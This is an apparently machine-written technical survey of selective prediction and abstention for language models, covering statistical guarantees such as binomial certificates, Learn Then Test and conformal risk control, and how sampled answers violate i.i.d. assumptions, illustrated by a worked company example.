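# Selective prediction and abstention with statistical guarantees when calibration answers are not independent and identically distributed

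## Abstention, calibration and four ways in which sampled answers break the usual assumption

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning concerned with models that may decline to answer. A selective predictor combines an ordinary classifier or language model, which returns an output for every input, with a rule that decides for each question whether to release the model's answer or abstain. The aim is to make the released answers reliable, which means leaving some questions unanswered. The older name for this is prediction with a reject option.

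An operator can choose how strict to make the abstention rule by measuring how the error rate changes with strictness on answers already marked right or wrong. Under the right conditions, the error rate in use will provably stay below a chosen level, even though nobody knows how the questions arise or how the model works inside. The main condition is that the marked answers resemble, in a precise sense, the answers the system will give later. With language models this condition often fails, and it can fail in several unrelated ways.

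### Selective risk and joint risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective predictor as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ produces an answer to the question $x$, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it abstains. In practice, $g$ nearly always compares a score, which ranks answers by apparent reliability, with a threshold, the value at which the system starts to answer. Some papers reverse the scale. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), for example, the system answers if an uncertainty score is low enough. The score need not be a probability, since it only has to rank more reliable answers above less reliable ones. If it does this badly, the guarantees below still hold, but the system can answer fewer questions.

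As a running example, suppose a company uses a language model to answer factual questions from its staff. It has drawn 200 of the staff's questions at random, sampled ten answers to each from the model, and had experts mark all 2,000 answers. These marked answers, which the company has kept out of the model's training, are its calibration sample. The company wants at most 10% of the answers that reach the staff to be wrong. The score could be how much the ten answers to a question agree.

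Take just one answer to each question for now, and suppose that at a threshold of 0.7 the system would release 120 of the 200 answers, 12 of them wrong. Three quantities describe this system:

- The answer rate, the share of questions answered, is 120/200, or 60%. Much of the literature calls it coverage.
- The selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system answered, comes out at 12/120, or 10%.
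- The joint risk, the probability that the system answers and is wrong, taken over all questions, comes out at 12/200, or 6%.

Joint risk is selective risk multiplied by the answer rate. Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it generalized risk, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the phrase "accepted-error mass". Lowering the threshold releases more answers, so the joint risk can only rise or stay the same, while the selective risk can rise or fall. The joint risk can also be small when the selective risk is high. For example, a system that answers 5% of questions and gets all of them wrong has a joint risk of 5% and a selective risk of 100%. The company's target concerns the selective risk because its staff see only the released answers.

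Benchmarks that allow abstention indicate how far current models are from such a target when they decide for themselves whether to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 short factual questions to language models, without search or other tools, and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. They define the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions combined. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 22% of its responses were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination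 rate, at 4%.

The 22% is a joint risk. The selective risk is between 22% and 24%, depending on how many of the remaining responses were partly correct answers (counted here as not wrong) and how many were abstentions. The hallucination rate has a different denominator from both, so 70% is not the chance that a given answer is false. A model that abstained from every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the original 2025 ranking.

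### What a guarantee can cover

Twelve errors in 120 released answers do not show that the company has met its target. If the true selective risk at that threshold were 14%, a sample of 120 would contain 12 or fewer errors about one time in eight. Choosing the threshold because it looked good on these same answers makes the observed error rate even more likely to understate the true risk. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this problem from the more familiar problem of confidence calibration, which is about whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated in that sense while the company still has no bound on the risk at the threshold it picked.

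A bound requires an assumption about how the calibration sample relates to later questions. The usual assumption is that the observations are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and, given that distribution, knowing some of them gives no information about the others. A weaker assumption is that they are exchangeable, that is, their joint distribution is the same in any order. If the company drew its 200 questions from a fixed list of 5,000 without repeating any, the draws would be exchangeable but not independent, since each draw removes a question from the list.

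Conformal prediction, the best-known method in this area, returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one and controls the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the correct answer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that independent draws are sufficient for its basic guarantee, but that it needs only exchangeability. This is because, if 200 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all are sorted. The guarantee is called "distribution-free" because it holds whatever the distribution of questions and answers, though the observations must still be exchangeable or independent. It is also called "finite-sample", which Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*,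 explains as holding for any sample size, including 200, and not just in the limit.

The guarantees themselves come in four kinds, and they are worth quite different things to a company with one system and one calibration sample.

A marginal guarantee is a bound that holds on average over draws of both the calibration sample and the new question. For the company, it describes the procedure it followed. The guarantee would hold even if half of all possible calibration samples led to a threshold with a selective risk of 5% and the other half to one with 15%, at equal answer rates. The company would not know which half its own sample belonged to.

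A high-probability guarantee is a bound that holds for the chosen threshold on all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv state it as $\Pr\{R(f,g) > r^*\} < \delta$, where $R$ is the selective risk, $r^*$ is the target, and the probability is over calibration samples. With $\delta = 5\%$, if many companies followed the same procedure, each with its own 200 questions, fewer than one in twenty would end up with a selective risk above 10%. This is much closer to what the operator wants to know, though a company whose risk is above 10% gets no warning.

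A coverage guarantee that holds for most calibration samples also implies a weaker marginal guarantee. If a prediction set misses the correct answer at most 10% of the time for all but 5% of calibration samples, its average coverage is at least $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, so its marginal error is at most 14.5%. Hulsman shows this in general form. The same arithmetic works for joint risk but does not carry over directly to selective risk, because a calibration sample that yields too lax a threshold usually also yields more answers, which gives it more weight in the average over answered questions.

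The other two kinds of guarantee apply to a stream of questions. A long-run guarantee means that the average share of wrong answers among those released ends up at or below 10% as the stream goes on. The company can rely on that limit over a long enough period, but the guarantee allows a bad month if better months make up for it. Methods of this type usually adjust the threshold as errors are found, so they need a steady supply of marked answers.

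An anytime guarantee is a bound that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, holds at every moment of the stream at once. The company can therefore check its figures every morning and stop or change the system whenever it likes. An ordinary high-probability bound, computed for one date, does not allow this because each extra check is another chance to be misled.

None of these guarantees applies to an individual question, or even to a kind of question. A system with a selective risk of 10% overall might be wrong on 2% of its answers about holidays and 30% of its answers about tax. A bound on risk also doesn't guarantee a minimum answer rate, since a predictor that never answers has a joint risk of zero. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a distribution-free lower bound on how much abstention a given risk target requires.

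### Sampled answers that cause no trouble

The randomness of language models does not cause the classical assumption to fail, even though a model may give different answers to the same question, whereas the classifier $f$ of Geifman and El-Yaniv is a fixed function.

Call the conditional distribution from which a model draws its answer to a question its policy, written $\pi(a \mid x)$. The policy includes everything that affects the draw: the model's weights, the instructions placed before the question, and sampling settings such as the temperature, which governs how far the draw favours the likeliest words. Suppose that questions come independently from a distribution $P(x)$, that the model gives one answer to each, and that the marking follows a fixed rule $r(z \mid x, a)$, where $z$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Then each triple of question, answer and correctness has the distribution

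$$P(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,r(z \mid x, a),$$

and the triples are independent of one another. If the policy stays frozen, the triples met in use come from the same distribution. The random draw of the answer is just one more ingredient in each observation, and every classical proof that needs independent pairs of scores and errors goes through.

The company can use all ten answers and still keep its observations independent. For each question, it picks one of the ten at random to release and computes the score from the other nine. Each question then yields one score and one label, so the company has 200 independent observations. When it uses the system, it has to sample, release and score answers in the same way.

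### The four breaches

The trouble starts when the company departs from that arrangement, and there are strong practical reasons to depart from it.

The experts have marked 2,000 answers, ten for each of 200 questions, but answers to the same question are not independent. If the model has a false belief about the founding date of a subsidiary, all ten answers may be wrong together. At an error rate of 10%, the standard error of an estimate from 2,000 independent answers is about 0.7 percentage points. If the ten answers to each question are always all right or all wrong, the sample carries only as much information as 200 independent answers, and the standard error is 2.1 points. A bound that treats all 2,000 answers as independent, to make full use of expensive labels, would then be far too tight. Exchangeability still holds for the questions, each taken with its block of ten answers, but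 not for the individual answers.

The second breach is calibrating under one policy and using the threshold under another. The company marks answers from the March version of its model (the calibration policy) and in June switches to a new version (the target policy), keeping the threshold at 0.7. The questions are of the same kind, but $\pi$ has changed, so a score of 0.7 may now correspond to a different error rate. Changing the prompt can also change the policy. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small open-weight models on 1,080 test questions, some of which called for an answer and some for abstention, and varied the wording of the prompt for three of the models. For Llama-3-8B, the wording alone moved the share of questions handled correctly by as much as 16 percentage points. The figure need not carry over to leading models, but it shows how an operator could change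 the policy while believing that the model was still the same.

Third, the company may use the calibration answers to choose or train the policy. Suppose it tries twenty prompts on the same 200 questions, keeps the one with the fewest errors, and reports those errors as if it had fixed the prompt beforehand. If every prompt has a true selective risk of 14% and releases 120 answers, each has about a one in eight chance of producing 12 errors or fewer and so appearing to meet the target. If the twenty results were independent, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one prompt would appear to meet it. The prompts share their questions, so the real figure is probably lower, but the reported error rate is still biased downwards. Fine-tuning the model on the marked answers causes the same problem, and it is harder to correct for because there is no list of candidates to count. The new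 policy depends on the calibration sample, so the old labels are no longer a fresh test of it.

The fourth breach is that, once the system is running, the company gets labels only for the answers it releases, because the labels come from staff, who can only complain about answers they saw. With a threshold of 0.7, the company collects no labels for answers that score 0.6, so it cannot learn from this feedback whether it could safely lower the threshold. If it moves the threshold in response to complaints, earlier labels determine which later answers get labels, and the observations depend on one another through time.

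All four breaches can occur together, for example when a company marks several answers to each question and retrains its model every month on complaints about released answers.

The questions themselves can also shift. If a change in the law leads staff to ask the system about pensions for the first time, $P(x)$ changes while $\pi$ stays the same. This can happen to any predictive model, whether or not it samples its answers, and the operator does not control it, unlike a change of version. The marking rule $r$ can also change, when a fact goes out of date. Statisticians had begun working on most of these problems before language models made them pressing. In 2022 Hulsman listed extensions of conformal prediction to shifted questions, dependent data, data from a different policy, and the "design problem", in which the data already seen determine what comes next. Work on language models does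 not always address these problems. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a system that sets its answer thresholds on held-out data, much as the company does, and explicitly does not claim conformal validity for the resulting selective risk if the distribution shifts or the data are not exchangeable.

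## Guarantees for independent calibration answers (1970 to 2026)

Suppose the company avoids all four breaches. It keeps one randomly chosen answer to each of its 200 questions, freezes the policy, and uses none of these answers in earlier decisions. Its 200 pairs of score and label are then independent draws from the distribution it will meet in use. The classical guarantees apply in this setting. Each of their proofs has a step that relies on independence or exchangeability, and the four breaches invalidate that step.

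### From known probabilities to labelled samples

The theory of abstention began with C. K. Chow's 1970 reject rule, which assumes that the probability of every possible label is known for each input. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $d$, the expected loss from giving the most likely label is the probability that it is wrong. The rule therefore answers when that probability is at most $d$ and abstains otherwise. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, credit Chow with the optimal trade-off between errors and rejections in this setting. The trade-off is optimal because the rule abstains on exactly the inputs where an error is most likely. Since the probabilities are known, the proof uses no sample and needs no assumptions about one.

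Nobody knows these probabilities for the answers of a language model. In a 2010 paper on the foundations of noise-free selective classification, El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption that they are known. They described a selective predictor by its risk at each answer rate, rather than assigning a penalty to abstention, and asked what a learner can achieve from labelled examples alone. "Noise-free" means that some classifier in a known class makes no errors. If the learner answers only where all the classifiers in that class that fit its training examples agree, it will never be wrong. This guarantee does not help the company, which has no class that is sure to contain an error-free classifier.

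In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv still considered risk against answer rate but no longer required perfection. They took a trained classifier and any score as given, and used a labelled sample only to choose the score threshold. The only statistical tool their method needs is an upper bound on an error probability, computed from a count of errors.

### The exact binomial certificate

Suppose that the company settled on its threshold of 0.7 before it looked at any labels, and that 5 of the 120 released answers turn out to be wrong, instead of the 12 in the earlier example. The observed selective risk is 4.2%. To rule out a true selective risk above 10%, the company asks how often a system with a risk of exactly 10% would do this well by luck:

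$$F(5;\,120,\,0.1)=\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{120}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{120-j}\approx 0.016.$$

This probability is the p-value of the test. It is below 5%, so the company can certify a selective risk of at most 10% at 95% confidence. The test passes with at most 6 errors. With 8 errors, the same sum is 0.14, so the company cannot certify that limit, even though 8 in 120 is only 6.7%.

The company can also invert the test to find the largest error rate at which it would still have a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is 8.6% for 5 errors and 11.7% for 8. The bound is at or below the target exactly when the test passes, which Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *Available Guardrails*. Geifman and El-Yaniv take the same bound from a 1992 paper by Gascuel and Caraux, and point out that the better-known analytic inequalities only approximate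 it. The difference matters in small samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each error counts as 0 or 1, would give the company an upper bound of 15.3% for its 5 errors.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which studies language models that reason under a fixed budget, gives the proof in steps. Here $r$ is the true selective risk at the chosen threshold, and $N$ is the number of calibration answers released.

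The first step is to condition on $N$, the number of answers that passed the threshold. Given $N = 120$, each of these answers is wrong with probability $r$, regardless of the others, so the number of errors has a binomial distribution with parameters 120 and $r$. This is the step that uses independence, and it also requires that the threshold did not depend on the labels. Conditioning on $N$ fixes the denominator of the selective risk, which is otherwise random, so the test can handle it.

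The second step is to compare $r$ with the 10% target. If $r$ is above 10%, a low error count is no more likely than it would be at exactly 10%, so the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for every value of $N$, so it also holds on average over $N$.

Exchangeability would not be enough for step one. Ten answers that are always either all correct or all wrong are exchangeable, but their error count can only be 0 or 10, so it does not follow a binomial distribution.

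### Searching for the threshold

The company wants to find the lowest safe threshold rather than guess one in advance, because a lower threshold releases more answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, finds a threshold by binary search. It sorts the calibration answers by score and tries the middle score first. If the upper bound on selective risk is below the target, it tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. It tries $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds for $m$ calibration answers, or 8 for the company's 200.

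Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for repeated tries by dividing $\delta$ by the number of tries. The chance that at least one of 8 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing (the union bound), so if each chance is at most 5%/8, or 0.625%, the total stays within 5%. At that level, 120 released answers may contain at most 4 errors.

Their best-known result concerns ImageNet, a collection of categorized photographs. They used about 25,000 labelled images for the search, about as many for testing, and a $\delta$ of 0.1%. For a network called ResNet-50, they guaranteed an error of at most 2%, counting an answer as right if the true category was among the network's top five. The system answered 59% of the test images and was wrong on 1.9% of those. Because the system answered about 15,000 of the calibration images, the search could accept a threshold with an observed error of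 1.8%, close to the 2% target. The choice of score made a much larger difference. They compared two scores on another network, VGG-16, at an answer rate of 60%, counting an answer as right only if the network's top category was correct. Thresholding the network's highest output gave an error of 10%, while a score based on repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off gave more than 20%.

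The proof sketch has a gap, however, because it applies the bound for a fixed threshold to every threshold in the search, while the search chooses all but the first based on errors on the same sample. The 8 thresholds it visits therefore depend partly on the sample, and dividing by 8 does not account for the others it might have visited. Dividing by 8 would be enough if the candidate thresholds were fixed beforehand and the true selective risk fell steadily as the threshold rose. After wrongly rejecting a safe threshold, the search would then move only to safer ones, so a first wrong acceptance could occur only along one fixed path of at most 8 thresholds. In general, the risk may not fall this way.

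The algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it, with the same correction, to the identification of molecules from mass spectra. Other work from 2026 treats the issue more strictly:

- *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* fixes a grid of $M$ thresholds without looking at the calibration sample and tests each at level $\delta/M$. For a grid of 20, that would allow the company 3 errors in 120. The resulting guarantee covers one declared combination of model, domain, budget and target, and an operator who reports several combinations has no joint guarantee across them.
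- *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) reports a certificate that uses the full calibration set both to build the grid and to compute the bounds, and labels it an estimate. For an exact guarantee it offers a variant that builds the grid on one part of the sample and computes the bounds on another.
- *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans every distinct calibration score with uncorrected bounds, and for that reason claims no finite-sample guarantee.

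### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gave a general treatment by recasting the choice of a threshold as a problem in multiple hypothesis testing. For each threshold on a grid fixed in advance, the operator computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the threshold's risk exceeds the target. The operator then applies any procedure that keeps the probability of even one false rejection below $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold whose hypothesis is rejected has risk no greater than the target. The operator may choose any of these thresholds, even using the same data, and would normally choose the one that releases the most answers.

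One such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds in the grid. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* includes a version of this kind, with exact binomial tests on an independently chosen grid. Fixed-sequence testing often does better. The operator orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strict to lax, tests each at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the company's four candidates have these results.

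| Threshold | Released | Wrong | p-value for a target of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 5 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 11 | 0.17 |

Fixed-sequence testing at 5% certifies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and stops at 0.6. The Bonferroni correction certifies none of these values because it requires a p-value of at most 0.0125.

Running the three tests at the full 5% level does not raise the overall risk of error above 5%. To certify any unsafe threshold, the procedure has to reach and pass the first unsafe one in the list, and it passes that one with probability at most 5%. This holds even if the risk does not fall as the threshold rises, and even if the p-values are dependent, as they almost certainly are when neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers. The calibration answers must still be independent of one another, because each p-value relies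 on a binomial count.

The order in which thresholds are tested affects how often the procedure succeeds. If the company had started at a threshold that releases 20 answers, the test would have failed even with no errors, because $0.9^{20}$ is 0.12, which is above 0.05. The procedure would then have stopped without testing any later threshold. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers, even when none are wrong. In their selective classification experiment on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that released fewer than 25 predictions.

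### What a certificate costs in labels

A valid test can still fail to certify a safe system. If the company's true selective risk at 0.7 is 5%, half the permitted level, 120 released answers will contain the 6 or fewer errors needed for certification only about 61% of the time. If the true risk is 9%, which also meets the target, the company will be certified about 8% of the time.

Priye and colleagues call this probability availability and compute the number of labels needed to raise it to 80%. For a target of 10%, a total failure probability of 5% and a true selective risk of 5%, one group of questions needs 179 released calibration examples. At the company's answer rate of 60%, that means labelling about 300 questions. If the operator wants a separate guarantee for each of several groups, all valid at once, each has to pass a stricter test:

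| Groups certified together | True selective risk | Released examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of released examples needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though the total still climbs steeply, to 22,500 for fifty groups. The gap between the true risk and the target matters far more. When it shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1, the number needed per group rises about thirtyfold. An operator whose model barely meets the target may do better to improve the model or raise the threshold than to collect more labels.

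Groups with too few examples can be merged until each has enough, and Priye and colleagues study how to choose the mergers. In simulations using the true error rates, good mergers raised the certified answer rate by an average of 15.7 percentage points compared with balancing the number of examples per group. With estimated error rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points. Building candidate mergers on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another raised the gain to 6.0 points. Compared with a stronger baseline, balanced groups in a random order, the average advantage was about 2 points and the median was zero, so the more sophisticated planning helped only in some cases.

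None of this planning may use the certification sample. According to Priye and colleagues, before drawing that sample the operator has to fix the score, the division into groups, the order of the thresholds, and the distribution the sample comes from. For a language model, fixing the distribution includes fixing the policy.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability because it uses ranks rather than the count of errors used in the binomial certificate. In split conformal prediction, its usual form, the operator trains the model on one part of the data and sets aside another for calibration.

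Let $s(x,y)$ be a number that is large when the candidate answer $y$ fits the question $x$ badly. (This reverses the direction of the reliability score used so far.) The operator computes it for the correct answer to each of $n$ calibration questions and sorts the results. For a permitted error of $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat\lambda$ is the $k$-th smallest value, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

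For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate whose value is at most $\hat\lambda$. With $n=200$ and $\alpha=10\%$, $k$ is 181.

The set misses the correct answer only if that answer's value is larger than the 181st smallest calibration value. Ties aside, exchangeability makes all 201 places in the joint ordering equally likely for the new value, and this is the only line that uses it. The new value is at most $\hat\lambda$ exactly when it occupies one of the first 181 places, so

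$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the correct answer})=\frac{181}{201}\approx 90.05\%.$$

The $+1$ in the formula for $k$ counts the new question. Without it, the operator would take the 180th value and get 180/201, or 89.6%, just short of the target.

This is a marginal guarantee, and under independence it is possible to say how much the realised set coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. Suppose that the values are independent draws from a continuous distribution with cumulative distribution function $G$. The set coverage, once the calibration sample is fixed, is $G(\hat\lambda)$. Applying $G$ to the calibration values turns them into independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such draws follows a Beta distribution:

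$$G(\hat\lambda)\sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

For the company, set coverage follows a Beta(181, 20) distribution, with a mean of 90.05% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. One calibration sample in twenty gives a set coverage below about 86.4%. Hulsman proves that when ties are possible, high set coverage is at least as likely as under the Beta distribution. The step to uniform draws needs independence, so exchangeability alone gives the average of 90.05% but not this spread.

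An operator who wants a high-probability guarantee can choose a larger $k$. With the 188th smallest of the 200 calibration values as the cut-off, the set has coverage of at least 90% on 95% of calibration samples. This leaves 12 values above the cut-off, which is also the largest number of errors in 200 that passes the binomial test. Hulsman traces this connection between the two methods to the tolerance regions that statisticians built from sorted observations in the 1940s.

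Set coverage of 90% does not limit selective risk to 10%. The company might release an answer only when the prediction set has a single member. If 25% of questions have single-member sets and all the misses fall among them, 40% of the released answers are wrong.

### Conformal risk control and joint risk

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the rank argument from missed answers to any bounded loss that can only fall as a setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on question $i$, with a maximum of $B$. The rule takes the least cautious setting that satisfies

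$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Adding $B$ means assuming the unseen question has the largest possible loss. When the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

Joint risk fits this scheme. Suppose the system answers when the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and let the loss be 1 if it releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or abstains. Raising $\lambda$ can turn a released error into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss never increases. To keep the joint risk at or below 5%, the company needs $(\text{released errors} + 1)/201 \le 0.05$, so it takes the lowest threshold with no more than 9 released errors among its 200 questions.

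The proof compares this threshold $\hat\lambda$ with $\lambda'$, the threshold the company would choose if it also knew the new question's label. This is the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 201 questions is at most $\alpha$.

1. Since the rule assumed the worst about the new question, $\hat\lambda$ is at least as high as $\lambda'$.
2. Because the loss can only fall as the threshold rises, the loss on the new question at $\hat\lambda$ is no greater than at $\lambda'$. This is the line that uses monotonicity.
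3. The threshold $\lambda'$ depends on the 201 questions only as a collection, without regard to order. Given that collection, exchangeability makes each of the 201 equally likely to be the new one. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is therefore the average loss, which is at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee is marginal, so the expected loss can exceed the target for a particular calibration set. In one experiment, the loss was the share of a tumour that a segmentation model missed, with a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10% (some of that spread is noise from the 781 test images). The procedure is also only slightly conservative. If the losses are also independent and never negative, and have no jump at any setting fixed in advance, the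 expected loss is at least $\alpha-2B/(n+1)$, which is within one percentage point of the target for the company.

However, the company's target is for selective risk. Dividing a joint risk of 5% by an answer rate of 25% gives a selective risk of 20%. Aiming for a joint risk of 2.5% would keep the selective risk to at most 10% only if the answer rate is at least 25%, and the answer rate depends on the threshold that the rule picks.

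### Why selective risk can rise with the threshold

Applying the rule directly to selective risk causes a problem at step 2. Under Chow's rule, a stricter threshold never raises the selective risk, because each step removes the inputs with the highest true chance of error. A score computed from a model does not guarantee this. In the original example, 12 of the 120 answers released at a threshold of 0.7 are wrong. If the system released 60 answers at 0.8, 9 of them wrong, the joint risk would fall from 6% to 4.5%, but the selective risk would rise from 10% to 15%. This can easily happen when the score is the agreement among ten sampled answers. A model that has firmly learned a false claim gives the same wrong answer ten times, so a stricter threshold keeps these errors while removing correct answers that the model phrased in different ways.

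One can still write a limit on selective risk as a limit on an ordinary average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a loss of 1 for a released wrong answer, 0 for a released right answer and $\alpha$ for an abstention. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. But this loss is not monotone in the threshold, because raising the threshold past a correct answer's score increases the loss on that question from 0 to $\alpha$.

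*Conformal Risk Control* offers a general repair for such cases, replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The repair does not help here, because every answer eventually becomes an abstention as the threshold rises, so the repaired loss is at least $\alpha$ on every question. The added $B$ then pushes the sum above the limit at every threshold, and the system abstains on every question.

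Ignoring the problem can fail badly. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse an example in which every setting on a grid except the last has the same unacceptable risk, and the observed losses at different settings are independent. As the number of settings grows, it becomes more likely that one looks safe by luck and the rule picks it. With 200 calibration questions, a target of 10%, and a true risk of 14% at every setting except the last, which has zero risk, their formula gives an expected loss of 7.4% for a grid of 20 settings and 13.7% for a grid of 100. Real thresholds share most of their answers, so there are fewer independent chances for one to look safe by luck, but the example shows that no guarantee can hold for every grid and every sample size.

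Aldirawi and colleagues then bound the damage. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a grid of $m$ settings, the last of which meets the target, the rule's expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$D(m,n)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality at each setting and a union bound over the grid. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent losses, so exchangeability is no longer enough. The excess is 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 calibration questions and 100 thresholds, and 5.6 points with 1,000 questions and the same thresholds. For the company, with 200 questions and 20 thresholds, it is 10.9 points, which is more than the target. Aldirawi and colleagues also construct distributions for which the excess is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so a better proof could not lower the bound much for this rule, though a different rule might have a smaller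 excess.

Angelopoulos instead uses stability. He compares the threshold chosen from $n$ questions with one chosen from those questions plus the new one, and calls the rule $\beta$-stable if leaving a question out raises the loss on that question by at most $\beta$ on average. If the rule with all $n+1$ questions keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha-\beta$, the rule with $n$ questions keeps it at or below $\alpha$. The proof uses exchangeability to equate the expected loss on the new question with the average loss over all $n+1$ questions, each left out in turn. This step does not require monotonicity, which is just one way to show that $\beta$ is zero.

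For selective prediction, Angelopoulos shows that

$$\beta\le\frac{2\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the sorted list of scores by which the threshold moves when one question drops out. A score that ranks answers well keeps $K$ small, since the error rate among the released answers then crosses the target once and moves away from it. If the error rate hovers just above the target over a long stretch of scores, a single answer can shift the threshold a long way. With 200 questions, a target of 10% and an average $K$ of 5, the bound on $\beta$ is 4.5 percentage points.

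Part of this slack is hidden in the paper. A bound of $\alpha+\beta$ on the constructed loss means that the joint risk is at most $\alpha$ times the answer rate, plus $\beta$. Dividing by the answer rate gives

$$\text{selective risk}\le\alpha+\frac{\beta}{\text{answer rate}}.$$

The corollary as printed omits the division of $\beta$ by the answer rate. In Angelopoulos's ImageNet experiment, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.006. The omission makes little difference when the system answers most questions, but at an answer rate of 25%, $\beta$ adds 2.4 percentage points to the selective risk instead of the 0.6 implied by the printed corollary.

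In that experiment, the uncorrected rule had an accuracy slightly below 90%, and the corrected one slightly above. Learn Then Test was much more cautious and varied more between samples because it gives a high-probability guarantee. A more serious problem is that $\beta$ depends on the unknown distribution. Angelopoulos estimates it by bootstrapping the calibration data and leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is good enough. With an estimated $\beta$, the finite-sample guarantee becomes approximate. The binomial test with a fixed sequence of thresholds remains the safer choice for an operator who needs a proven bound on selective risk from a few hundred labels.

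### Certifying the answer rate as well

A bound on risk alone does not guarantee a minimum answer rate, so Yu and Liu certify three quantities: an upper bound on the selective risk, a lower bound on the answer rate, and a lower bound on a utility that adds the value of released answers and subtracts a penalty for each abstention. All three bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the operator chooses the thresholds after seeing the results for the whole grid. The loss need not be monotone. It can also take values between right and wrong, such as the share of pixels that a system labels incorrectly, in which case the errors no longer form a binomial count.

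Yu and Liu avoid dividing by the random number of released answers by averaging a quantity that is 0 for an abstention and the loss minus $\alpha$ for a released answer. Its population mean is at most 0 exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. They bound this mean with an inequality that uses the observed variance. When the system abstains on most questions, most of the values are 0 and the variance is small, so the bound is tighter than one based only on the range of the loss. As the minimum answer rate $\pi$ shrinks, their margin of error grows like $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ instead of $1/\pi$. At an answer rate of 5%, these factors are about 4.5 and 20.

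The gains depend on the task. On COCO, a collection of images in which systems label every pixel, the method certified an answer rate 22 percentage points higher than a baseline using Hoeffding's inequality. On ADE20K, a similar collection scored with a right-or-wrong loss, the baseline did better. The paper also understates the scope of Learn Then Test, listing it as not addressing selective risk, although the 2021 Learn Then Test paper certifies selective risk on ImageNet.

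The proof requires independent data split into three parts. The first is used to train the model and the score, the second is used to fix the grid, the targets and $\delta$, and the third is used only once, for certification.

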